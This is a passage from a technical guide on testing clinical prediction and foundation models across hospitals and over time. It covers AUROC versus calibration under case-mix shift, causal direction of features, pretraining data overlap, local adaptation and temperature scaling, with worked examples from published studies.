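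In the diagnosis example, the feature is a finding that the disease produces, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Among 1,000 patients at hospital A, 100 have the disease. The finding is present in 80 of them and in 90 of the 900 patients without the disease, so a patient with the finding has a risk of 80 in 170, or 47%. At hospital B, 300 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the same risk is 240 in 310, or 77%. For a feature with two values, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it is 0.85 at both hospitals.

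In the prognosis example, patients belong to a low-risk group with a 5% risk or a high-risk group with a 40% risk. The high-risk group makes up 20% of patients at hospital A and 60% at hospital B. The model's predicted risks are correct for both groups at both hospitals, but AUROC falls from 0.765 at A to 0.718 at B. Among patients without the outcome, 14% are in the high-risk group at hospital A and 49% at hospital B, so at B a patient with the outcome more often has the same predicted risk as a patient without it. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC might decide to retrain the model unnecessarily.

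The shortcut example resembles Butler and colleagues' case study of a model that detects melanoma in photographs. Dermatologists draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, and the marks appear in the images. Suppose 20% of lesions are malignant at both hospitals. Dermatologists at hospital A mark 80% of malignant lesions and 10% of benign ones, while those at hospital B mark half of each. The environment now has an arrow to the feature itself, so neither theorem applies.

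The model does badly on both measures at hospital B. Marked and unmarked lesions have the same 20% risk there, so AUROC is 0.50. The predictions are 47 percentage points too high for half of the lesions and 15 points too low for the other half, which gives an ECE of 0.31. The Brier score is 0.28, compared with 0.16 for a model that gives every lesion a risk of 20%. The evaluator could not have predicted this by comparing the frequency of melanoma, which is the same at both hospitals.

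Suppose a visible sign also has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 at both hospitals. A model that uses this sign has an AUROC of 0.70 at both, and its predicted risks of 37% with the sign and 10% without it are correct at both. Its AUROC is lower than the shortcut model's at hospital A, where the shortcut model reaches 0.85, but higher at hospital B. A developer who chooses between the two using held-out data from hospital A will therefore choose the shortcut model, which fails at hospital B.

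### Correct risks for every combination of features

The calibration theorem applies only if the model gives the correct risk for every combination of features, which a good calibration curve does not establish.

In the prognosis example, a model that predicts 12% for everyone is calibrated at hospital A, where 12% of patients have the outcome. At hospital B the rate is 26%, so the prediction is 14 percentage points too low, even though the features cause the outcome and the risk within each group has not changed. The model was already wrong for both groups at hospital A, where its prediction was 7 points too high for low-risk patients and 28 points too low for high-risk patients. These errors cancel at hospital A because it has four low-risk patients for each high-risk one.

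Of the four levels of calibration, the constant model has moderate calibration, whereas the theorem assumes strong calibration, at least for the features that the model uses. Van Amsterdam's text defines calibration at the moderate level, but his proof assumes that the error is zero for each combination of features. ECE, ICI and the calibration slope test moderate calibration at most, so they cannot confirm that a model has strong calibration.

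The same problem can affect a probe. The foundation model turns each record into several hundred numbers, and patients with different risks may get nearly the same numbers. The average risk among those patients then depends on the mix of patients at the hospital. An evaluator can run a partial check at the training hospital by measuring calibration separately in the groups that will be more common at the new one. For example, if the new hospital treats older patients, the evaluator can check calibration among the oldest patients in the existing test set.

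### Evidence from validations and simulations

Van Amsterdam first illustrated the theorems by simulating a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In his prognostic simulation, the average risk is about 9% in screening and 33% in the other two settings. A perfectly calibrated model would have an AUROC of roughly 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in the general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. The AUROC is lower in the hospital than in the general practice, even though the outcome is equally common in both, because the hospital patients' risks lie closer to their average.

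He then tested one prediction of the theory on real models, using a published review of cardiovascular prediction models. The data that he needed were available for 1,170 external validations of 342 models. He measured how far AUROC changed between the original study and each validation, relative to its original distance from 0.5:

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{new}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}$$

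If diagnostic models predict from effects and prognostic models from causes, $\delta$ should vary more among prognostic models. Its variance was about 8.2 times as high among prognostic models as among diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

This agrees with the AUROC theorem but is weak evidence for it. Only 16 of the validations, covering 11 models, were diagnostic. The measure also magnifies changes in models with a low original AUROC. A fall of 0.05 gives a $\delta$ of −0.17 from a starting AUROC of 0.80 and −0.25 from 0.70, so the two types of model could differ in variance just because their original AUROCs differed. Van Amsterdam also says that sorting models into diagnostic and prognostic may be too crude.

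He could not test the calibration theorem because the review had no quantitative data on calibration. Such data are often missing. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a review of prognostic models for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver. Nearly all of the models had been assessed for discrimination, but fewer than half for calibration.

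Fehr, Piccininni and colleagues (2023) used calibration as their main measure in *Assessing the transportability of clinical prediction models for cognitive impairment*. They drew a causal graph of cognitive impairment, estimated the strength of its arrows using data from 1,737 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease, and used it to simulate patients. They trained some models on direct causes of impairment, such as age, education and the APOE ε4 gene variant, and others on its consequences, such as brain volumes and a cognitive test score. They then changed the simulated population in four ways, one of which lowered the mean age from about 74 to 35.

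In that younger population, the ICI of a logistic regression on direct causes worsened by a median of 0.009, while that of a regression on consequences worsened by 0.300. AUROC changed by 0.02 or less in both, so it would not have revealed the difference. When Fehr and colleagues instead lowered the frequency of APOE ε4 from 47% to 5%, the ICI of models that used consequences worsened by only 0.008 more than that of models that used causes. Whether a model used causes or consequences therefore mattered most under the largest change in population.

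The failure in the younger population was more complicated than the one in the diagnosis example. The share of people with cognitive impairment fell only from 70.0% to 68.3%, so prevalence cannot explain such a large error. The average cognitive test score rose from 27.3 to 29.6, which means scores must have changed among people with the same cognitive status. Van Amsterdam therefore describes the setting as a mixture of predicting the outcome from its effects and from variables that share a cause with it.

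The simulation also illustrates the condition about correct risks. Random forests and boosted trees were less well calibrated than logistic regression in the original population, and their calibration changed markedly in the new populations even when the models used only direct causes. Fehr and colleagues say that the pattern they found holds only for models that are very well calibrated to begin with.

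No real data from other hospitals were available to compare with the simulation. The simulation's youngest population was also far younger than the people in the original study, who were aged 55 to 90. In the fitted equations, impairment became slightly less likely with age, although doctors know it becomes more likely.

### Features on both sides of the outcome

Calling a task "diagnosis" or "prognosis" does not establish whether its features are causes or effects of the outcome. Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues (2020), in *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling*, compare two single-feature diagnostic models for Alzheimer's disease. One uses the gene variant APOE ε4, a cause of the disease, and the other uses the level of tau protein in the spinal fluid, which they treat as an effect. They expect the APOE ε4 model to stay calibrated in a population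 where the variant is more or less common, if the causal mechanism is the same there. The tau model will probably lose calibration in a population with different tau levels.

The causal direction between a predictor and the outcome can depend on how the developer defines the outcome. Piccininni and colleagues define Alzheimer's disease by its underlying pathology, which raises the level of tau. Fehr and colleagues predict cognitive impairment, and their graph includes tau as one of its causes. Both directions can be right, because the pathology may raise tau and lead to impairment later.

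Most clinical foundation models use both causes and effects of the outcome they predict, because a health record contains age and smoking status along with symptoms, test results and prescriptions. Van Amsterdam suggests that developers who want one measure to stay dependable should use only causes or only effects where possible. This is easy in a regression with ten features but much harder in a model that uses the whole record.

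However, a mixture does not always spoil calibration. Suppose the outcome for the two risk groups in the prognosis example is a disease that produces the finding from the diagnosis example, with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. A high-risk patient with the finding has a risk of 84% at either hospital. A model that uses both the risk group and the finding can therefore stay calibrated, because it accounts for the risk group, the cause that the environment changes. A model that uses only the finding gives the same patient a risk of 52%, the average for patients with the finding at hospital A. At hospital B that average is 74%.

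Fehr and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. In the younger population, the ICI of a logistic regression on all the variables worsened by 0.031, far less than the 0.300 for consequences alone. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether a mixed model includes the causes that differ between the hospitals.

### Hidden causes and spectrum effects

Health records leave out many causes of disease. If one of these causes is more common at the new hospital than at the training hospital, patients with the same recorded features have a higher risk at the new hospital, and calibration can fail even when every recorded feature is a cause of the outcome.

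Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, work through a simple case where the feature is again APOE ε4 and the outcome is Alzheimer's disease. In their model, the disease requires both a set of hidden factors $U$ and either the gene variant or a set of alternative causes $V$. A carrier therefore develops the disease whenever $U$ is present, while a non-carrier develops it only when $V$ is present too.

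They assume the causes are independent. In their first population, 30% of people have $U$ and 15% have $V$, so the risk is 30% for carriers and 4.5% for non-carriers. In the second, these shares are 40% and 20%, and the risks rise to 40% and 8%. A model trained on the first population therefore underestimates risk for both groups in the second. But sensitivity falls only from 0.690 to 0.682 and specificity from 0.804 to 0.782, so AUROC falls only slightly, from about 0.75 to 0.73.

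This is almost the pattern that van Amsterdam's theorems predict for a diagnostic model, even though the only feature here is a cause of the outcome. An evaluator who sees stable AUROC and poor calibration can't conclude that the model predicts from effects, because a shift in hidden causes can produce the same results.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that the risks for carriers and non-carriers both stay the same only if $U$ and $V$ are equally common in the two populations, so that all of the difference in disease frequency comes from the gene variant. They doubt that a comparable assumption is realistic even for QRISK3, a cardiovascular model with up to 22 predictors, because environmental exposures and access to preventive care also vary between populations. A foundation model that reads thousands of codes has the same problem with any cause missing from the record.

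Diagnostic models have a related weakness. The AUROC theorem assumes that patients with the disease look alike at both hospitals, apart from chance, and that patients without it do too. But one hospital may see more advanced disease than another. Doctors call the resulting variation in a test's accuracy a spectrum effect. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity depends on which other conditions the remaining patients have. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, where a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure but only 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure.

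These effects are common enough to matter. *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Leeflang, Rutjes and colleagues, 2013) used 23 meta-analyses covering 416 studies. *The spectrum effect* summarises a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which had a significant association between prevalence and accuracy. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies and found that higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity and higher sensitivity.

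In the diagnosis example, prevalence rises by 20 points, so a decline of that size would lower specificity from 0.90 to between 0.88 and 0.80. If sensitivity stayed at 0.8, AUROC would fall from 0.85 to between 0.84 and 0.80. The risk after a positive finding would be between 63% and 74%, lower than the 77% in the table but well above the 47% that the model predicts. For a diagnostic model, an evaluator should therefore expect AUROC to change a little and calibration to change much more.

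### When neither measure changes

Van Amsterdam argues that if only one of calibration and AUROC changes at a new hospital, that is stronger evidence that the model is robust than if both stay the same. A real shift in case-mix should change one of them, so if neither changes, the two hospitals probably have similar patients. He even says that this proves the settings were not meaningfully different.

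AUROC and calibration can both stay the same even when a model has handled a substantial change in case-mix, because AUROC can return to its old value by coincidence. In the prognosis example, suppose the high-risk group makes up 44% of patients at a third hospital, compared with 20% at hospital A. The outcome frequency rises from 12% to 20%, but the predictions are still right and AUROC is still 0.77. A small test set can also hide real changes, because the intervals around both measures are wide.

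An evaluator can tell these cases apart by comparing the two hospitals on outcome frequency, the spread of predicted risks and the features most likely to differ, such as age, referral route and equipment. If all of these match, the test at the second hospital is little more than another in-distribution test.

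## Designing and reading a test across hospitals

Before testing a model at another hospital, an evaluator has to decide which hospitals count as new, how many to hold out, whether their data may have entered pretraining, and how far the model may adapt to them, because each decision changes what a good result means.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example of why hospitals run such tests themselves. Epic had already supplied it to hundreds of hospitals in the United States when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

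### What counts as a new hospital

A second hospital in the same health system may share the training hospital's laboratory, record software and treatment guidelines, so a test there mostly shows whether the model works with different patients and staff. A hospital in another health system may also have its own coding habits and rules for ordering tests. In another country, the admission criteria and usual treatments may differ too. Another vendor's record software may store the same event under a different code, or not at all. Comet's health systems all use Epic's software, so testing it at another Epic hospital would test it at a new site with the same vendor.

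Datasets with different names can come from the same hospital. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, for example, both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026) trained a probe on MIMIC-IV and adapted it to MIMIC-III with a few local labels. The two datasets differ in documentation style and coding system, so the experiment tests transfer across those differences, but the paper rightly describes it as transfer within one institution.

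The more things differ between two hospitals, the harder it is to explain a failure. If a model trained on adults in Boston fails at a children's hospital in Toronto, the cause could be age, treatment, coding or software. An evaluator with access to several hospitals can test the model at one that resembles the training hospital in most respects and at another that differs from it in many.

### One hospital or each in turn

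Testing on a single held-out hospital shows how one model performs in one place. With several hospitals, the evaluator can test on each one in turn after training on the others. This shows how well the training procedure works for hospitals outside the training data. It does not directly test the final model, which the developer usually trains on all the hospitals.

Repeating pretraining for each held-out hospital usually takes too much compute for a foundation model, so evaluators often refit only the probe. This leaves the "held-out" hospital's data in the pretraining set.

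Another design trains on data from one hospital at a time and tests on data from each of the others. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026), a single-author preprint, did this with seven foundation models for pathology images and, for comparison, CLIP, a general image model. The data came from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node images from five hospitals, which gives 20 ordered pairs of training and test hospitals. The hospitals differ in scanner, staining and patients, but all use the same definition of tumour.

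This design can separate the effect of the training hospital from that of the test hospital. When all the training labels were used, average ECE had a standard deviation of 0.043 across test hospitals and 0.020 across training hospitals. For AUROC, both standard deviations were 0.008. Calibration depended more on where Koyun tested a probe than on where he trained it, so a calibration result from a single test hospital could easily mislead.

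### Whether the hospital's data entered pretraining

An evaluator usually knows which patients' data trained the probe, but it can be harder to find out which patients' data trained the foundation model. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pretrained image models on white blood cells. They trained probes on the public Acevedo dataset and tested them on three others (Matek, MLL23 and Raabin) from different microscopes and laboratories.

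Sharma and Tapadiva then checked which datasets had been used to pretrain DinoBloom, a family of foundation models for blood cells. They found that all of them had been used except Acevedo. MLL23 was hard to spot because the DinoBloom paper calls it "LabAnonymous", but they identified it as the same set of 41,906 images from the Munich Leukemia Laboratory. DinoBloom had therefore been pretrained on all three test datasets, although the probe had not been trained on any of them.

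To test whether such exposure can inflate a result, they fine-tuned a general image model with no special training on blood cells, using labelled Matek images. They then trained a new probe on Acevedo, as before, and measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a combined score for precision and sensitivity across cell types. Macro-F1 rose by 0.281 on Matek and by 0.148 on MLL23, which they had not used for fine-tuning. About half of the gain on Matek was therefore specific to the dataset the model had seen.

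This experiment probably overstates the effect of ordinary pretraining, because the fine-tuning used labels, which also taught the model the task. Sharma and Tapadiva found no clear sign that exposure had inflated DinoBloom's own results. When they trained probes on the other datasets, DinoBloom did best on Acevedo, the one dataset it had not seen. But Acevedo is an easier dataset, so they could not rule out inflation.

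With health records too, whether a benchmark represents a new hospital depends on where the model was pretrained. EHRSHOT is a public benchmark of records from Stanford Medicine. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) describes RAVEN, a model pretrained at NYU Langone. EHRSHOT represents a new hospital for RAVEN but not for CLMBR, which was pretrained on Stanford patients. Comparing the two on EHRSHOT would favour CLMBR because its pretraining data reflect Stanford's patients and coding.

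A hospital's data can stop being a fair test if developers look at the results repeatedly, since each look may influence the next version of the model. *ICare-DT* (2026), which forecasts the course of intensive-care patients, reports that its MIMIC-III test data had been read in 21 earlier campaigns, none of them registered in advance.

### How much adaptation to allow

An evaluator can apply a model to a new hospital unchanged, or first adapt it with local data. The table lists the main options.

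| Adaptation | Local data needed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | Features of the test patients | Do the model's predictions hold here as they are? |
| Adjustment without labels | Features of a batch of patients | Do they hold after a correction for differences in the inputs? |
| Recalibration | Outcomes for some patients | Does the ranking hold, so that only the probabilities need correcting? |
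| Local probe | Outcomes for enough patients to train on | Does the pretrained model's representation contain what is needed to predict here? |
| Continued pretraining and a local probe | A large body of records, with outcomes for some patients | Is the pretrained model a better starting point than training from scratch? |

Testing without adaptation is the only direct way to check whether the learned relation holds at the new hospital. With a local probe, the model can do well even if the relation has changed completely. For example, if a lactate order is a weaker sign of sepsis at the new hospital, the local probe learns a smaller coefficient for it.

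A local probe can still be the best choice for a hospital with enough labelled patients, but a good result from it is no evidence that the model will work unchanged at other hospitals.

### Making outcomes and features comparable

The same name can refer to different outcomes at two hospitals, or even in two studies of one hospital. In Jiang and colleagues' MIMIC-III data, about 6% of discharges led to readmission within 30 days. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* reports a rate of 0.6% in its MIMIC-IV data. Both datasets come from the same hospital, so the tenfold difference probably has more to do with how the researchers selected admissions and counted readmissions than with the patients. If an evaluator overlooked this, a model that was well calibrated on the first dataset would seem to overestimate risk badly on the second.

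Outcomes based on laboratory results are harder to harmonise than they look, because they depend on which patients each hospital tests. A glucose level below 3 mmol/L means the same thing everywhere, but a hospital can only record one if it measures glucose. If the evaluator counts untested patients as not having the outcome, a hospital that tests more people will appear to have more hypoglycaemia.

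The timing of an outcome can also be uncertain. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained models on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital within 30 days of admission to intensive care, using data from the first six hours. They tested the part of the model that uses structured records, without retraining, on three other databases: eICU-CRD, which covers 208 hospitals in the United States; MC-MED, from Stanford Health Care; and HiRID, from a hospital in Bern. That part had no pretraining, but a foundation model would face the same difficulties.

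HiRID and MC-MED do not give the time of death, so Ismukhamedova and colleagues estimated it from the length of stay. They then shifted the times of death to test how much errors could matter. The 30-day results hardly changed, but for death within 48 hours, a 24-hour shift in eICU-CRD affected 1,917 of 5,055 deaths and changed AUROC by 0.05.

Features also need to be handled consistently. eICU-CRD could supply only 18.4% of the model's input columns. In an earlier version of their pipeline, Ismukhamedova and colleagues filled missing values with zeros during training but with training averages in eICU-CRD. AUROC in eICU-CRD was 0.594, and the average predicted risk was 33 percentage points too high. When they used training averages for both, AUROC was 0.727 and the average predicted risk was about 2 points too high. The mismatch looked like a failure to generalise, and it had no effect on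 the results at the training hospital.

Foundation models for structured records lose information when a hospital uses codes outside their vocabulary. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports that more than 20% of the medical codes in EHRSHOT had no match in the vocabulary of its model, EHR-FM, until the researchers aligned the two coding systems. An evaluator should therefore report what share of the inputs could be matched, because a model that fails after losing half of its inputs may have learned relations that still hold at the new hospital.

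### Carrying a temperature to another hospital

Temperature scaling can correct a model's probabilities at the hospital where the developer fits the temperature. To test whether the correction also works elsewhere, Ismukhamedova and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on MIMIC-IV validation data and applied it unchanged to the other three databases. The table gives the 30-day results for the model that used structured records alone.

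| Database | Patients or stays | Deaths | AUROC | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Error in the highest-risk tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 9,806 | 10.6% | 0.897 | 0.016 | 0.006 | −3.0 points |
| HiRID | 33,666 | 6.1% | 0.833 | 0.027 | 0.018 | −5.1 points |
| MC-MED | 2,575 | 10.0% | 0.774 | 0.037 | 0.035 | +16.7 points |
| eICU-CRD | 138,868 | 9.2% | 0.727 | 0.029 | 0.036 | +9.2 points |

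The last column is the mean predicted risk after scaling minus the observed death rate. The temperature improved calibration on MIMIC-IV and HiRID, made little difference on MC-MED and worsened it on eICU-CRD.

The direction of the original error helps explain this. All the fitted temperatures were above 1, which raises the average prediction when most risks are well below 50%. In HiRID, the model had underestimated risk by 2.4 percentage points on average, and scaling reduced this to 1.8. In eICU-CRD, it had overestimated risk by 0.7 points, and scaling increased this to 1.9.

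The model's error was also much larger than average among patients with the highest predicted risk. In MC-MED, the mean prediction was only 1.6 points too high overall, but 16.7 points too high in the top tenth of predicted risk (95% interval 10.5 to 22.9). The model underestimated risk in the lowest tenth, which offset part of this error in the overall average.

When Ismukhamedova and colleagues used local outcomes to recalibrate the model, no single method worked on every dataset. Fitting a new temperature corrected the calibration on HiRID but not on MC-MED. Platt scaling, which also fits an intercept, corrected it on MC-MED but overcorrected on eICU-CRD.

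Sharma and Tapadiva found a larger failure in blood-cell images. For tasks with several classes, they computed ECE from the gap between the model's confidence in its chosen class and how often that class was right. The average ECE was 0.004 on held-out Acevedo images and 0.35 on the other three datasets, where the probes were far too confident. A temperature fitted on Acevedo reduced the 0.35 only to 0.32. The probes were already well calibrated on Acevedo, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and could change little.

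Fitting a temperature with labels from the test dataset reduced ECE to 0.07 but did not improve the classifications, because temperature scaling does not change which class has the highest probability. Macro-F1, which had fallen by between 34% and 72% from at least 0.98, therefore did not recover. Recalibration can show that a model is unsure, but its predictions may still be useless to the hospital.

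*When Validation Fails* (2025) gives a similar example, though its blood pressure prediction model is not a foundation model. At the training hospital, the model explained about 25% of the variation in systolic pressure. In eICU data, it did worse than predicting the average for everyone, with an $R^2$ of −0.170. Recalibration with local data raised this only to 0.024, hardly better than predicting the average.

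### Adjusting the inputs without labels

A hospital without labelled outcomes can still correct for systematic differences in the inputs. A simple method is to subtract the local average from each number in the representation and divide by the local standard deviation. If a scanner shifts every image in the same way, this removes the shift.

It can also remove useful information. Most white blood cells in a typical blood sample are neutrophils, so the local average mainly describes neutrophils. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the method helped when the test data contained equal numbers of each cell type, but reduced macro-F1 by 0.07 when the mixture was realistic. Evaluators who used only artificially balanced data would have recommended a method that makes the model worse in practice.

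Another version first uses the probe's predictions to sort the cells into types, then gives each type equal weight in the average. It raised macro-F1 in all 18 combinations of three datasets and six cell-type mixtures, by 0.059 on average. ECE fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, so the hospital would still need labels to correct the probabilities.

### When more training labels help calibration elsewhere

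Koyun tested whether more labelled data from the training hospitals improves a model's calibration at a new hospital. The test used the Camelyon17 hospitals and increased the number of labelled image patches per training hospital from 140 to 14,000.

Using more labels usually lowered ECE at the test hospital. ECE rose in only 10 of the 160 combinations of eight models and 20 hospital pairs, and it fell by 0.149 on average. The probes ranked patches well at the test hospitals, with average AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.996 when they used all the labels. A temperature fitted at the training hospital made ECE worse in 16% of the tests.

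Differences in tumour prevalence between hospitals are a common source of miscalibration, but these tests exclude them because Koyun sampled the patches so that half from every hospital showed tumour. In practice, such differences could cause calibration errors that more labels from the training hospital would not correct.

Koyun separately tested four pairs of datasets in which the definition of the outcome also changes. In one, he trained a probe to distinguish two kinds of colorectal polyp and tested whether it could detect tumour in lymph-node tissue. AUROC on these pairs was about 0.5. More training labels increased ECE in 28 of 32 combinations, and temperatures fitted on the source data raised it in 61% of the tests. We can learn little from these results about moving a model between hospitals, because there is no reason to expect a probe trained for one task to work on the other.

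One possible reason extra labels can be harmful is that a probe's predictions become more extreme as it learns its original task better. This added confidence is partly justified if the probe's ranking holds in the new setting, but it only produces larger errors if the ranking is no better than chance.

Koyun then combined both experiments and found that the effect of more training labels on ECE changed near a transfer AUROC of 0.85. More labels increased ECE in 86% to 88% of combinations below that value, depending on the AUROC band, and in 1% to 8% above it.

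The evidence for a threshold of 0.85 is weak for hospitals. Of the 40 combinations below it, 32 come from the pairs with different outcome definitions. The other eight are hospital combinations, and ECE rose in seven of them, compared with three of the 152 hospital combinations above 0.85. The pattern therefore appears among hospitals too, but all eight below 0.85 involve CLIP, which was not designed for pathology. Koyun describes the pattern as an association in these datasets, not a general threshold.

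If calibration at the new hospital gets worse as the developer adds labels from the training hospital, an evaluator has reason to check discrimination at the new hospital, because the model may no longer be ranking patients there correctly.

Comparisons between models need more caution, because Koyun used the same regularisation strength for every probe. When he varied it on three datasets, with training and test images from the same source, the ranking of the models by AUROC stayed similar, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82 with the original ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The average correlation for the ranking by ECE before temperature scaling was 0.02. Rankings by ECE were more stable on the four pairs with different outcome definitions, with a correlation of 0.59. He did not report the same check for the hospital pairs.

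### Local probes and continued pretraining

Guo and colleagues ran one of the first large studies of adaptation between hospitals, and it is still worth reading closely because local probes are now more widely used. They moved CLMBR, a model with 141 million parameters trained on the records of 2.57 million patients, from Stanford to The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and to MIMIC-IV.

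The test covered eight outcomes: death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results. Guo and colleagues converted both hospitals' records to a common format and assigned 70% of patients to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing. For each outcome, they trained a probe for the Stanford model on local patients. In a second version, they first continued pretraining the model on local records. For comparison, they trained gradient boosting models, which combine many decision trees, from scratch at each hospital.

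| Hospital | Model | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SickKids | Local gradient boosting | 0.855 | 0.015 |
| SickKids | Stanford model with a local probe | 0.880 | 0.005 |
| SickKids | The same, after continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.006 |
| MIMIC-IV | Local gradient boosting | 0.807 | 0.016 |
| MIMIC-IV | Stanford model with a local probe | 0.828 | 0.007 |
| MIMIC-IV | The same, after continued pretraining | 0.848 | 0.005 |

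The improvement in AUROC over gradient boosting was statistically significant only after continued pretraining. The improvement in ECE was significant in both versions.

Every probe learned its probabilities from local outcomes, so the low ECE is evidence about the Stanford representation, not about how well Stanford's probabilities transfer. A low ECE is also easier to achieve when outcomes are rare, and those at SickKids have an average frequency of about 4%.

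Pretraining on a suitable population also seems to matter. When Guo and colleagues moved a model pretrained at SickKids to MIMIC-IV, or the reverse, it did worse than the Stanford model. Stanford's dataset was larger and included a children's hospital as well as adult care, so its patients resembled those at SickKids more than the move to another country might suggest.

After continued pretraining, a probe trained on only 128 labelled patients matched the average AUROC of gradient boosting trained on all the labels. Guo and colleagues also used the full validation set to choose the probe's settings, because they assumed hospitals would have a larger set for evaluation anyway, so a hospital with only 128 labelled patients in total could not repeat the experiment.

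These small training sets contained equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome where possible, so the raw probabilities were far too high. Before computing ECE, Guo and colleagues corrected each probability $p$ using the local outcome frequency $b$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

At SickKids, where 0.6% of patients died in hospital, this recalibration turns a prediction of 50% into 0.6%. The ECE from these experiments therefore measures the calibration of a probe that has also been recalibrated locally.

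Later studies used less adaptation. RAVEN was tested on EHRSHOT with no local training. For every disease tested, it had a lower AUROC than the best model trained on all the Stanford labels. The RAVEN paper attributes the difference partly to missing information and incompatible coding. EHR-FM was tested with a few labelled Stanford patients per disease, after the codes had been aligned. At about the same model size, it had a higher AUROC than CLMBR for nearly every number of labelled patients, even though CLMBR was pretrained at Stanford.

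Fine-tuning can improve a model's discrimination but worsen its calibration. Earlier versions of *ICare-DT*, trained on eICU data, predicted death in MIMIC-III with AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.808 before fine-tuning. AUROC improved with fine-tuning on more MIMIC-III patients, but ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.078. Evaluators should therefore measure calibration again after any fine-tuning.

### Events at each hospital and the spread between hospitals

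Each test hospital needs enough patients with the outcome, because the total across hospitals can be large even when each hospital has few. Of the 37,960 SickKids patients in Guo and colleagues' study, 92 had a severely low sodium level. A 15% test set would contain about 14 of them. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.783 for this outcome, with a 95% interval from 0.579 to 0.957, so its true performance could be anywhere from barely better than chance to excellent.

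By the same calculation, only two of the eight outcomes at SickKids would reach the suggested minimum of 200 events in the test set. A hospital that tests a model without training a probe can use all of its patients for the test and so reach that number much sooner.

The number of image patches in a test can overstate how much evidence it provides. Koyun used 20,000 patches from each Camelyon17 hospital, but each hospital's patches came from about ten slides, and most of the tumour patches came from two or three of those. Patches from the same slide share a patient and a staining process, so they provide much less information than the same number of patches from different patients.

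Adding patients from one hospital makes the estimate for that hospital more precise, but measuring how much performance varies between hospitals requires more hospitals. An evaluator should therefore report AUROC, the calibration intercept and slope, and the number of events for each hospital, with intervals. Ismukhamedova and colleagues treat eICU-CRD as one cohort in their main results, so those results do not show whether the model overestimated risk at most of the database's 208 hospitals or only at some.

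An average over hospitals can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose five large hospitals have calibration intercepts of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0, which looks perfect. A prediction interval estimates the range in which the intercept of one more hospital would probably fall. If each hospital is large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible, and the intercepts roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for $K$ hospitals is:

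$$\bar\alpha \pm t_{K-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ is the average intercept, $s$ is the standard deviation between hospitals, and $t_{K-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t-distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. In this example, $s$ is 0.32 and $t_4$ is 2.78, so the interval runs from −0.96 to 0.96. At a sixth hospital, a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to a real risk between about 9% and 40%. The calculation also assumes that the sixth hospital is the same kind of hospital as the other five, so data from five teaching hospitals in one country would provide little evidence about a rural clinic in another.

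Finally, some of the variation can come from the training process rather than the hospitals. Ismukhamedova and colleagues trained five versions of their model that differed in the types of training data, each with five random seeds. The versions' AUROCs differed by less than 0.001 on MIMIC-IV but ranged from 0.802 to 0.833 on HiRID, which has none of the extra types of data. Averaging over a different set of seeds could change the results by as much as the versions differed, and the effect of the seed was about eight times as large on HiRID as on MIMIC-IV. A developer who trains a model once and tests it at one new hospital cannot tell how much of the result is due to the seed.

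## Testing across time and under changed treatment

A test at another hospital often uses data from a different period too. Michigan Medicine tested the Epic Sepsis Model on patients from 2018 and 2019, but Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* that Epic had developed it on data from 2013 to 2015. Some of the model's poor performance may therefore have come from its age. A temporal test removes this ambiguity by keeping the hospital the same and changing only the period.

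### Setting up the test

An evaluator can set up a temporal test in five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train only on records from before it.
2. Apply the cut-off to every stage of training, including pretraining, the probe and any temperature scaling.
3. Leave out training patients whose outcome nobody could have known by the cut-off date.
4. Divide the later patients into successive periods, and measure AUROC and calibration in each.
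5. Train a second model on recent data, and compare both models on the same recent patients.

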